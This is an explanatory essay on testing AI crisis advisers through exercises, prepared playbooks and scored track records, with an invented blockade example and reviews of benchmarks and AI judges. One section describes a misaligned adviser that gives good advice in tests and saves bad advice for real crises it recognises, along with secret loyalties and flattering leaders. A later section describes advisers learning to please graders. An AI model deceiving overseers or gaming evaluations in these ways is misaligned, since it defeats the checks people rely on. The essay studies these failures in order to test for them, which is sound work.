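# Testing Crisis-Advice AI Before a Crisis: Exercises, Prepared Playbooks and Track Records

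## Why crisis advice has to be checked beforehand

In crisis advice, an adviser describes an unfolding emergency to leaders, sets out their options and the expected consequences of each, and makes a recommendation. Many governments have a permanent office to produce it. The American one, the National Security Council, dates from the years after the Second World War. Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, which draws on a CNN investigation, reports that Congress wanted to stop a president from running a global war without a system for gathering information, presenting options and warning of consequences.

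Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce crisis advice in minutes, and officials have started to ask for it. A leader who receives such advice usually has to act on it before anyone can tell whether it is good. One proposed remedy is to do the checking before a crisis, by running the AI system through rehearsed crises, writing contingency plans early and letting critics challenge them, and scoring the system's advice over many trials.

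Checking crisis advice beforehand is already a practical need. In October 2026 two Democrats in the US House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about press reports that he had spent hours in December 2025 consulting Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, he reportedly asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear from the letter whether the answer influenced anyone.

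A second case did reach the armed forces. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and details from a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write an intelligence report, which went out across the military. *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, reports that four people familiar with the episode told CNN that troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence.

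### Why nobody can check it in time

Suppose a government learns that a hostile neighbour's navy will turn back every tanker bound for its main port. The next tanker is due in two days. An AI adviser recommends sending a frigate to escort it through.

The government's staff could check some of this, because the picture of the situation consists of facts. In principle, somebody can count the warships or find out who owns the tanker. In practice, the other side hides some facts and fakes others, and early reports contradict each other. Even an error about a simple fact may be caught only at the last moment, as happened with the Chinese ship's cargo.

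The list of options is harder to check, because nobody can notice a missing option without thinking of it. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded to invented high-stakes decisions. They often went straight into detailed analysis of the question as posed, when a good adviser would first have asked whether it was the right question and who else should be involved. This is one person's reading of a handful of answers. Still, a hurried reader would miss such a fault, since every line of the analysis may be accurate.

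Expected consequences are the hardest part of crisis advice to check. They are forecasts of what other governments, shipping companies and frightened publics will do, and Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that computers, however powerful, face severe limits in making such judgements in complex environments. If that is right, a good adviser will sometimes be wrong and a poor one sometimes right, so a single outcome is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. Leaders also see only the outcome of the option they chose. If the frigate sails and the neighbour backs down, nobody finds out whether the neighbour would have backed down anyway. The recommendation also depends on a value judgement, such as how many sailors' lives to risk for a month's fuel, which no later event can settle.

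Time pressure makes these problems worse. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes two military systems that had human operators. American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, and operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, reportedly lacked the time to verify its recommendations. A blockade moves much more slowly and gives leaders days to decide, but the questions are also much wider, and some of the options are irreversible. A government cannot undo the sinking of a ship, and it may find a public ultimatum nearly as hard to retract.

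Errors in most of the work people give to AI systems are easier to catch and correct than errors in crisis advice. A programmer who gets bad code from a model runs it, sees it crash and asks again. Doctors use AI to sort large numbers of medical images and decide which ones a human should review first. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) contrasts this use with crisis decisions, where high pressure, unreliable information and hard moral choices make AI difficult to rely on. A false alarm in a scan leads to a second look, and a hospital sees enough scans to count the errors. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar contrast in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In the hard sciences, he said, people eventually learn whether a technology works, but on many political questions the best answer remains a probability even after all the data are in. He added that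 a Go program can learn from millions of games, whereas there is only one history, and its large events are interconnected.

### What the Carnegie workshop found

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an early expert workshop on this problem from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. Chivvis and Kavanagh presented specialists in technology and in the region with a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They asked how AI would change the speed of decisions, the reading of the other side's intentions, groupthink, and the balance of power between government departments.

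At one point, a group of experts was offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest courses of military action and explain the likely results. Before they would place any confidence in it, the experts first wanted to know about the underlying system and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its recommendations against the judgement of the human experts present.

Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow commanders' decisions, because an AI system produces new material that somebody has to weigh and authenticate. A common expectation was that AI would speed up these decisions, as Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, had argued in November 2023. AI used by others added further delay. The scenario included a false video of Taiwan's president under arrest, which could bring public pressure for a tougher response before anyone had disproved it.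 The experts also struggled to interpret Chinese moves after receiving intelligence that an AI system might be choosing them.

Besides the risk of delay, a group with too much faith in the system might converge on its view. One participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Under time pressure, even experienced people could hesitate to contradict it. So the same adviser could waste a group's scarce hours or discourage its best members from speaking, depending on what the group believed about it beforehand.

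Chivvis and Kavanagh thought prior experience could be decisive, because leaders who already knew the system's strengths and weaknesses could use it quickly when time was short. The evidence for this is thin. The assistant was hypothetical, so nobody scored any real advice, and the workshop did not compare experienced and inexperienced groups. It did produce a list of questions that serious people ask when an AI adviser appears in a crisis, and somebody could have answered most of them months earlier. Experience can also make people comfortable with tools that are wrong. A leader who has used an adviser twenty times without learning how its advice turned out has gained confidence in it without finding out whether it is reliable.

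### Mistaken advisers and misaligned ones

A test of an AI adviser has to rule out both error and misalignment. The adviser may be mistaken because it lacks information, misreads a report, or has a poor model of how navies behave. Or it may be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those of the people it serves. A misaligned system might correctly predict that the escort will provoke a fight and still recommend it.

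Misalignment can arise in several ordinary ways. Training may reward something that only resembles good advice, such as telling leaders what they like to hear. The company that built the system may have a stake in the advice. Shulman's example is a regulator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker and receives a proposal very favourable to that company. Someone may also tamper with the system deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* raises the possibility that the head of an AI company could instil "secret loyalties" in AI systems that others then use.

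Rehearsals are better at exposing a mistaken adviser than a misaligned one. A mistaken adviser makes much the same errors in rehearsal as in a real crisis, so if the rehearsals are realistic, counting its errors gives a fair estimate of its reliability. A misaligned adviser can have good reason to give excellent advice in rehearsal and save its bad advice for a real crisis, particularly if it can recognise a test. *What's important in AI for epistemics*, Lukas Finnveden's essay on using AI to improve human knowledge and judgement, suggests that a scheming AI could probably mislead people even on short-term forecasts, which they can check, if it did so only in recognisably rare, high-stakes situations. A real blockade would be one of those situations.

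Counting successes therefore does little to protect against a misaligned adviser. Finnveden suggests having a red team (people or AI systems whose job is to find flaws in a plan or system) make an AI as subtly misleading as possible, then seeing whether the people it advises notice. If they do not, they should assume that a scheming system could fool them too, even if it has a clean record.

Some faults fall between the two. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that an assistant built by the Department of Defense might unintentionally recommend different courses of action from one built by an outside agency. Like misalignment, this bias pushes advice in a particular direction, but nobody is hiding it. It should therefore be as visible in rehearsal as in a crisis, provided the testers can compare the assistant with one built elsewhere.

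### Three routes in peacetime

Not everyone expects such checking to work. Ben Goldhaber hopes that trustworthy AI advisers will help governments avoid catastrophe. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he assumes that they will give good answers, but one of his reasons for doubt is that people may find it too hard to validate them. Nobody seems to have argued for using exercises, playbooks and track records together to solve this problem. Each has its own advocates, who mostly had other purposes in mind.

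An exercise is any rehearsal of a crisis, from a discussion around a table to a full drill with staffs and communications. A wargame is a more structured exercise in which people or AI systems make decisions in an invented conflict and see the consequences. Wargames traditionally used maps, counters and rules, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes, and many now run on computers. Somebody must decide what each move achieves, using fixed rules, judgement or both. Wargamers call this adjudication, and it matters a great deal when a wargame tests advice. Suppose an adviser recommends sending a frigate as an escort through a blockade. The advice will look good if the umpire rules that the blockading navy lets the frigate through, and bad if the umpire rules the opposite. Professional wargamers have written about this problem, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) takes their practices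 as a model for cases where an AI system does the grading.

In *Play to prevent*, Peter Rautenbach of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, argues for using wargames to map the dangers of AI in nuclear decisions. He also worries that people may rely too heavily on a machine when time is short. Exercises can reveal this overreliance because leaders consult the AI adviser while the situation keeps changing.

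They also let testers compare an AI adviser with human ones. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, describes a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait that begins when an American destroyer loses power and Chinese forces block attempts to help it. Two versions of a National Security Council committee managed the crisis at the same time, one made up of human participants and the other of OpenAI's GPT-4, which played every role with no special training. The human committee served as a baseline, which is what testers compare an adviser against. In most offices, the baseline is the existing staff working without the adviser. A score means little without a baseline, since human advisers get crises wrong too.

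A playbook is a plan that an office prepares in advance for a type of crisis, including the conditions for using it and for abandoning it. This allows the slow work to be done before the crisis, when there is time for it. Lawyers, naval officers and a red team can spend a month looking for flaws in a plan for escorting tankers, so that in the crisis leaders have the smaller task of judging whether the situation meets the plan's conditions. *Project proposal scenario analysis group for AI safety* is the closest published work. It urges people who work on catastrophic AI risks to identify levers, resources and key uncertainties in advance. It concerns human planning for AI scenarios, so having an AI adviser draft plans for ministers, and having others try to break them, goes well beyond it. Preparation also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. According to Ynet's account of the CNN investigation,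 the US military had rehearsed an Iranian closure of the Strait of Hormuz for years, but the administration still underestimated Tehran's willingness to attempt it. The White House rejected the investigation's claims.

A track record is the scored history of one adviser's advice across exercises, past cases and real events. It should show how often the advice is good, and on what kinds of problem. Shulman and Finnveden are the clearest advocates, and both want to use questions with known answers to learn about questions whose answers are unknown. Shulman would test which rules of reasoning lead AI systems to correct answers, then check whether the same rules still catch an AI trained to deceive. Finnveden would use forecasts of the nearer future to learn about longer-range ones.

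The standing objection to track records comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. He told Breaking Defense (2025) that an AI early-warning system could predict accurately in peacetime, make its users complacent, and then fail in a nuclear crisis unlike anything in its training data. His January 2025 statement that AI cannot respond to novel conditions is too sweeping for current systems, but he is right that a track record covers only the conditions in which it was compiled.

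### The secretariat and its blockade adviser

An invented example can put numbers on these routes. Suppose a national security secretariat, the office that prepares papers for a country's leaders in a crisis, has acquired an AI adviser. The country imports most of its fuel by sea, and the secretariat worries most about a blockade. The secretariat has one year to find out whether leaders should listen to the adviser, and how closely.

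The testing budget covers 300 scored runs. In each run, the adviser works through one scenario, from the first confused reports to a final recommendation, and the testers score the result. Staff time costs more than machine time. If writing, adjudicating and scoring a run takes two days of an official's time, 300 runs take 600 working days, or a full year's work for nearly three officials.

The secretariat divides the runs among 30 scenario families of ten runs each. The runs in a family share one basic situation. In one family, the neighbour declares a customs inspection zone and begins stopping ships. In another, mines that nobody admits to laying turn up outside the main port. Within each family, the testers vary details such as the flag on the first tanker, the days of fuel left in storage, and whether an ally has promised help. The secretariat's staff also work through some of the same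 scenarios without the AI to provide a baseline.

Before the first run, the testers also write down which errors they will count as severe, meaning advice that would cause grave, irreversible harm if leaders followed it. Advice to fire on a civilian tanker in the mistaken belief that it carries troops would qualify, but recommending an escort a day too late probably would not.

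## Deciding what good advice is and scoring it

The secretariat can use its list of severe errors to decide which advice should count most heavily against its adviser. It also needs a way to recognise good advice, and a single overall mark would be a poor one. An adviser can give every warship's position correctly but leave out an option that any diplomat would have raised, or recommend a sensible course based on a report it made up.

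In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, written for a July 2026 workshop on technical AI governance, Pozniak and Sania (2026) recommend dividing foreign-policy work into small tasks and testing an AI system on each, with an accountable person combining the results. Their table lists five tasks. A system that maps the actors in a dispute should cover all of them, name its sources, mark what is uncertain and leave out nothing important. A system that watches for escalation should be well calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten of the events it rates 70 per cent likely happen. It should also resist deliberate deception without raising constant false alarms. For a menu of policy options, testers look at trade-offs, legality, less escalatory alternatives and a red team's objections. The other two tasks are wording draft documents and monitoring agreements.

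The table has no row for the recommendation itself. Pozniak and Sania think it is easier to test whether a system cited its evidence accurately, or stayed within the law, than whether it "solved" a foreign-policy problem. A leader facing a blockade will still want a recommendation, so the secretariat has to score it as far as it can. Pozniak and Sania ask testers to state what they can evaluate directly, what experts must judge, and what nobody can resolve. That division applies to the six parts of crisis advice roughly as follows.

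| Part of the advice | Testers can score directly | Experts must judge | Nobody can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and sources | Whether each claim matches the scenario file and each citation supports it | Whether the summary stresses what matters | Facts that the other side keeps hidden |
| Warning signs | Planted signs found and false alarms raised | Whether the adviser reads an ambiguous move sensibly | What a real adversary privately intended |
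| Range of options | Overlap with a list that experts wrote beforehand | Whether the options are workable and really differ | Options that nobody has thought of |
| Forecasts | Probabilities against what happened, in past cases and real events | Forecasts about invented events | What would have followed from the options leaders rejected |
| Recommendation | Severe errors, and contradictions with the adviser's own facts | How well it serves the leaders' stated priorities | Whether those priorities are right |
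| Admission of ignorance | Whether the adviser notices a fact that testers removed | Whether its caveats would help a leader decide | Gaps that the testers missed too |

Facts and warning signs are the easiest to score, because the testers wrote the scenario and know what is in it. In a scenario about sea mines, they might plant a notice from a neighbouring country that closes a stretch of water to its own shipping two days before the first explosion. They might also add a harmless naval parade. An adviser that flags everything will find the notice, so the testers have to take off points for flagging the parade.

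Forecasts are harder to score, because in an invented crisis a failed forecast may show only that the adviser and the umpire disagree. Probabilities should be scored numerically in past cases and live events, where the outcome is real. In invented crises, experts can still judge whether a forecast was reasonable.

Scoring options is hard because the experts' list will have gaps. If the adviser proposes a good option that the experts missed, such as asking a neutral country to inspect the cargo, the experts should add it to the list and score everyone again, including the staff.

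Defining success for the recommendation is partly a political act, as Pozniak and Sania put it. The secretariat can at least ask its leaders to write down their priorities before the test, such as how long they would ration fuel before risking a ship. An adviser that explains how its recommendation depends on those priorities should then score higher than one that presents the same course of action as the only answer.

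### What existing benchmarks measure

Pozniak and Sania also looked for published research that tests AI on this kind of work. They screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, and narrowed these to 1,370 candidates, which they sorted with help from AI models. They found 12 relevant papers. Five evaluated AI on real statecraft, and seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. They also checked 500 records that the screen would have rejected and found no relevant papers. They acknowledge that they did not screen full texts, and that governments and suppliers may run classified tests that no search of public work would find.

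The number is probably too low even for public work, because the five direct evaluations leave out a well-known benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Pozniak and Sania discuss in the same paper. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built it with the company Scale AI, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers then swapped different countries into each scenario to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three fixed answers.

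In one question, a state has declared a border treaty void and wants its neighbour to return to negotiations. The model must recommend either accepting the treaty or sending troops to occupy the disputed area. A human adviser would probably suggest something in between, such as arbitration or quiet talks, but the model can't do that or ask for more information.

The CFPD benchmark measures models' leanings. Jensen and colleagues say that their questions have no correct answers and that they make no claim about accuracy. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model gave significantly more escalatory answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added DeepSeek V3, which also leaned towards escalation. All eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and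 Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. These models are old, so the ranking is a poor guide to what an office would buy today. The method is still useful because testers can repeat it on each new model far more cheaply than a full simulation.

The difference between countries is hard to interpret, though. Advice to a state with a large navy perhaps should differ from advice to a state without one, and nobody can separate prejudice from good judgement when there are no correct answers to compare against. The secretariat could make a cleaner comparison in its customs-zone family by changing only the flag on the first tanker, from one neutral country to another of similar size and with similar treaties. If the recommendation also changed, the adviser would need to explain why.

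In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine models write their own plans for 136 anonymised scenarios from wars since 1945. Three AI judges scored the plans against checklists, with points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and keeping one's own troops alive. They scored compliance with the laws of war separately. This is closer to real advice than fixed answers are, but each scenario is a single engagement in which the fighting has already begun. A leader facing a blockade has to decide whether to fight at all, and the scoring gives no points for avoiding a fight.

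WARBENCH does include a good test of whether models admit what they don't know. Li and colleagues deleted a growing share of the sentences in each scenario and scored the plans again. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, scored 0.84 out of 1 with the full text, 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences gone and 0.52 with 60 per cent gone. Contradictory reports lowered its score more, to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of the details. When short of information, the models tended to fall back on crude comparisons such as troop numbers instead of asking for what was missing. Li and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so an office should repeat the test on its own adviser before assuming it has the same weakness.

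### Severe errors and fair comparisons

Testers need to define severe errors before they see any advice, because afterwards they will have reasons to bend the definition. An official who has spent months on the system may call a reckless recommendation "robust", while a colleague who never wanted the system may call the same recommendation a disaster. A few such disputes can change the result. If the adviser makes 15 severe errors in 300 runs, reclassifying five of them as minor cuts the severe-error rate by a third.

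The definition should also leave out luck. Advice to fire on an unidentified ship is a severe error even if the ship turns out to be a warship, since the adviser did not know that at the time. The definition should be concrete enough for two people to apply it separately and agree. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* gives a good example. In it, Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models and counted the strikes they ordered on civilian objects and the civilian casualties they were willing to accept. All three models struck civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Drinkall could count the strikes without claiming to know the right strategy in any of these crises.

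Besides the baseline of staff working alone, Pozniak and Sania recommend testing the model alone and people working with the model. Testing people with the model comes closest to what leaders will receive, since an official will normally read the AI's advice before a minister does.

Suppose the adviser alone makes severe errors in 5 per cent of runs and the staff alone in 10 per cent. If the staff catch most of the adviser's mistakes, the two together may do better than 5 per cent. If the staff stop thinking once they have read the adviser's paper, they will pass its errors on and may miss dangers they would otherwise have noticed. The adviser's score is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing the staff while they use it.

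Officials who have worked through a scenario once cannot come to it fresh a second time, so a comparison of work done with and without the AI should use two teams, each on a different version from the same family of scenarios. Graders should not know who wrote each paper. AI prose is often recognisable, so somebody should put every paper into the same template before the graders see it.

### The umpire's power

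Scoring the advice is a separate job from umpiring, but the umpire's rulings easily sway the grader's marks. Wargamers have several methods of adjudication. Suppose the leaders send the frigate, and the umpire uses a 20-sided die. Under rigid adjudication, the umpire follows a rulebook, which might let such an escort through on a roll of 9 or more, a 60 per cent chance. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rulebook's 9 but can change it, for example to 11 because the frigate's radar is faulty, and should record the reason. Under free adjudication, the umpire sets the odds from experience. A panel of umpires can also estimate the odds separately and use the median, which limits the influence of one eccentric member.

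According to *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017), Prussian officers tried to calculate the outcomes of battles with rigid rules. Other countries took up wargaming after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, and methods that relied on the game director's judgement became more popular. Using judgement is faster and works for moves that no rulebook covers, but it brings in the director's own beliefs.

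Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that game designers wrongly treat umpires as impartial controllers when they are the dominant players. Whoever decides what each move achieves also decides what kind of world the other players are in. He thinks the usual methods fail when a problem is new and data are scarce, as in a regional nuclear conflict. A blockade is better understood, but the secretariat could still be misled if its umpire believed that navies always back down when challenged. Bold advice would succeed in run after run, and the adviser's excellent record would show only that it agreed with the umpire.

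Downes-Martin's remedy is to study umpires' behaviour as closely as players'. He also objects to treating players' decisions as the main product of a game, because he considers the reasons behind them more valuable. For the secretariat, graders should therefore mark the adviser's reasoning, and the umpire's rulings should serve only to move the story along.

### How often a judge disagrees with itself

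Many testers now use an AI model as the umpire or grader because it can handle hundreds of runs cheaply. *Thumb on the scale*, an October 2026 preprint by Daniel Epstein of Monash University and the Long Game Project, measures how consistent such a judge is. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Epstein reused 378 actions from nine games of a single exercise. For each action, the player had estimated the chance of success, and a 20-sided die had decided the result. Epstein had AI judges rule on the actions again with the same die rolls, so any change in outcome came from the judge. For example, one action had a stated chance of 60 per cent and a roll of 10. It succeeded under the exercise's rules, which set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, but failed when Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing.

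He then ran the same judges a second time. Under the semi-rigid method, Claude Opus 5 reversed 2.9 per cent of its own outcomes and Gemini 6.1 per cent, compared with 15.9 and 13.5 per cent under the free method. Replacing one model with the other changed the share of outcomes reversed by only about three percentage points more than running the same model again, a difference too small to confirm with nine games. On this evidence, an office should decide how much freedom to give its judge before choosing which model to use.

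The usual checks would have missed much of this. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rules had produced, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only eight. An auditor who looked only at the success rate would have seen little wrong. The amount of disagreement within the panel did not show which rulings were fragile. The judges could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

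One of the exercise's conclusions rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run. Another rested on 15, and its count changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. The secretariat should therefore be wary of any finding that depends on a handful of judgements, such as one about a single scenario family.

This experiment measures the stability of the rulings, not their correctness. Epstein had no right answers to compare them with, and no human umpires. A judge who starts from a rulebook number was always likely to be steadier than one who starts without it, and a bad rulebook would produce consistently bad rulings. Six weeks passed between the first runs and the repeats, so some of the change may come from updates to the models. Epstein also works with the project that built the exercise he was checking.

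Li and colleagues compared AI judges with human experts on 27 cases. The AI judges matched the experts' verdict on legality 88.9 per cent of the time when they used the experts' checklist, and 71.1 per cent without it. The checklist also reduced the share of lawful plans wrongly judged unlawful from 20 per cent to 6.2 per cent. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that limiting an AI judge's freedom can make it more accurate as well as more consistent.

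### What an unsteady judge does to the secretariat's results

Suppose the secretariat uses an AI judge to decide whether each of its 300 runs contains a severe error. The judge rules twice on each run, and the two rulings disagree 15 per cent of the time. Assume that the judge's errors are independent, and that it is as likely to miss a real severe error as to report one that isn't there. If the judge errs with probability *e*, its two rulings disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 15 per cent gives an *e* of about 8 per cent.

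Now suppose the adviser actually makes a severe error in 5 per cent of runs, or 15 out of 300. The judge correctly flags about 14 of these, but it also wrongly flags about 23 of the 285 sound runs. The secretariat therefore sees 37 reported severe errors, a rate of about 12 per cent.

| How often two rulings disagree | Judge's error rate | Real severe errors caught (of 15) | Sound runs condemned (of 285) | Apparent severe-error rate |
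|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | about 8 per cent | about 14 | about 23 | about 12 per cent |
| 5 per cent | about 2.6 per cent | nearly all | about 7 | about 7 per cent |

The noise also makes differences in error rates look smaller. If the staff make severe errors in 10 per cent of runs, the less steady judge reports about 17 per cent. An adviser that makes half as many severe errors would then appear to make nearly three quarters as many as the staff, and the secretariat might decide it was hardly worth having.

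If the assumptions hold, the true rate can be recovered by subtracting *e* from the apparent rate and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*. Having the judge rule three times and taking the majority also reduces the distortion, because it cuts the judge's error rate from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Real judges break these assumptions. A judge that always mistakes a customs boarding for an act of war will give the same wrong ruling on every run, so disagreement between runs reveals only random errors. The 15 per cent figure also comes from Epstein's free method, in which judges decided whether an action in a game succeeded. Nobody has shown that judges are equally inconsistent when they look for severe errors in advice.

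People should therefore check the judge's results. Officials could read all 37 runs it flagged, to remove most of the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many severe errors it missed. That is far less work than grading 300 runs by hand. Even with perfect grading, the sample size would still limit how much a count of 15 severe errors can prove.

### Hindsight and advisers that please the scorer

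Graders who know how a crisis ended tend to think that anyone could have predicted it. If a mine sinks the tanker, an adviser that put the chance of mines at 10 per cent looks careless, although 10 per cent may have been the right estimate at the time. Graders can avoid this by marking each piece of advice before the umpire rules on what happens next, using only the information that the adviser had. Pozniak and Sania similarly argue for examining the steps that led to the advice in real diplomacy, where the consequences of a decision can take years to appear and nobody can trace them to one choice.

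Past cases are harder because both the graders and the adviser may already know the history. Li and colleagues replaced the names of countries and places with labels such as "Nation A", and removed scenarios that the models seemed to remember from training. Experienced diplomats will still recognise some cases, so the secretariat can ask each grader whether they recognised the case and set aside the marks of those who did.

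If a supplier tunes its system to raise its marks, the system may also learn to produce whatever graders like to see, such as more caveats or more references to international law. A plan can look careful and still be dangerous. One in WARBENCH, written by DeepSeek-V3.2, described at length how government troops would protect a crowded hospital, but it also ordered snipers to shoot at fuel cans on vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that some of those vehicles were in the hospital's shared courtyard, where an explosion could kill the people the troops were supposed to protect. A hurried grader using a checklist might have given the plan full marks for mentioning the hospital.

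One remedy is to withhold the scenarios and marking schemes from the supplier and to save several of the 30 scenario families for the final test. A score that falls sharply on the unseen families suggests that the adviser has been learning the test. The judge should also come from a different developer than the adviser, because, as Epstein notes, earlier research found that AI judges favour their own writing. WARBENCH does not meet this standard, since all three of its judges were among the models it ranked.

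Epstein would also use automatic checks for anything a fixed rule can settle, such as whether a plan needs more ships than are available, and publish how much of the final score depends on the judge. If that share is 15 per cent, a biased or gullible judge can move a simple total by no more than 15 per cent. The secretariat could test the graders by having a red team write polished papers, each with a severe error hidden in it, and slip them in among the real ones. Each flawed paper that gets a good mark exposes a weakness that the adviser could learn to exploit.

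## Running exercises with the AI adviser in them

Once the secretariat has decided how to mark advice, it can design exercises to test its adviser. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, distinguish wargames that train people from wargames that answer a question. Analysts using the second kind may play a game once or twice to explore an unfamiliar problem, or have many groups play the same game and compare the results. The secretariat has a question about its adviser, and a single session would be weak evidence, so it needs a game it can repeat.

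In the cheapest exercise, the adviser works through a scenario alone. The secretariat can afford hundreds of these runs, but they don't show what officials do with the advice. Finding that out takes a team of perhaps four officials using the adviser for a day, with an umpire and a few colleagues playing the hostile neighbour. An exercise with ministers, secure telephones and a press office costs far more. It may be the only way to find out whether a minister reads past the first line of the adviser's paper, but few governments will manage more than one or two a year.

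Of its 300 runs, the secretariat might give 280 to the adviser working alone and 20 to teams of officials who use it. Another 20 sessions, in which other officials work without the AI, provide the baseline. With four officials in each, the 40 sessions take 160 working days of players' time, on top of the 600 days the runs already need. The sessions with people are the only ones that resemble how a government would use the adviser, but they will look like the obvious thing to cut if money runs short.

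### Writing the scenario families

For each family, the testers write a file describing what is really happening and why, which neither the adviser nor the players see. In the customs-zone family, the file might record that the neighbour's government wants a concession on fishing rights and does not intend to sink anything, but that one of its captains is reckless. Whoever plays the neighbour can then respond consistently to a move that nobody foresaw. Without the file, that person makes up motives during the game, and two runs of the same scenario may test different things.

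With ten runs, testers can vary two details of the scenario, such as whether leaders face a deadline and whether an ally has promised help. Running each of the four combinations twice leaves two runs, which a red team can use for a version that targets any weakness found in the first eight. The testers should report those two runs separately, because a scenario written to make the adviser fail can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

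Some scenario families should reward doing very little. In a few, the neighbour's warships should go home after a week. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, point out that wargames push players towards action in a way that real life does not. If every scenario contains a blockade that needs breaking, the test will never catch an adviser that mistakes a naval exercise for a blockade.

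AI can do much of the scenario drafting. The US Army War College has language models write detailed scenarios for its teaching wargame, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. Panda and Reddie think scenario writing is the most valuable immediate use of AI in wargaming, because designers now spend so much time on it. When the exercise tests an AI adviser, though, using the same model to write the scenarios and give the advice is risky. Both may rest on the same mistaken idea of how navies behave, and the adviser will seem better informed than it is. The secretariat should use another developer's model to write the scenarios and have a naval officer read every one.

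### Two tests of AI advice

An AI can take part in an exercise as the adviser, the opponent, or a stand-in for a whole team. Few published exercises have tested anything close to the adviser's job. One that did is the Taiwan Strait game that NSI ran once, in December 2023, with GPT-4 alongside a human committee.

The human committee threatened force, used offensive cyber operations, imposed wide sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly reacted to Chinese moves and focused on high-level diplomacy. The people playing China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 they attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion.

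This one game cannot show that cautious advice invites attack. The players of China were Americans on NSI's own staff, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. The human committee had decided not to defend the islands with force either. Playing the game ten times with different people as China might have shown whether there was a pattern.

Comparing the two sets of decisions produced the more useful findings. GPT-4 proposed evacuation and humanitarian plans, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. Committee members later said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. GPT-4 also left some questions unanswered and kept its opening priorities while the humans revised theirs. The operators did not repeat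 questions because they wanted to keep the exercise realistic, so it is unknown whether asking again would have produced an answer.

In that game, GPT-4 decided on behalf of a committee, and no official used its advice. The US Air Force came closer to real use in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. Software teams had two weeks to build tools that propose courses of action, which are detailed plans for a military task, and the Air Force compared the tools' plans with those of military staff. The main figures for DASH 2 come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Those for DASH 3 come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account.

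| Trial | Measure | Military staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Speed | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Usable plans | No figure given | "On par" with staff overall; 70 per cent in one case |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Speed | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Usable plans | 48 per cent | 97 per cent for the best tool |

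The DASH 2 accuracy figure should be read with caution. A general on the project told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that their mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the press release a few days earlier. Both accounts can be true if the staff also made many mistakes.

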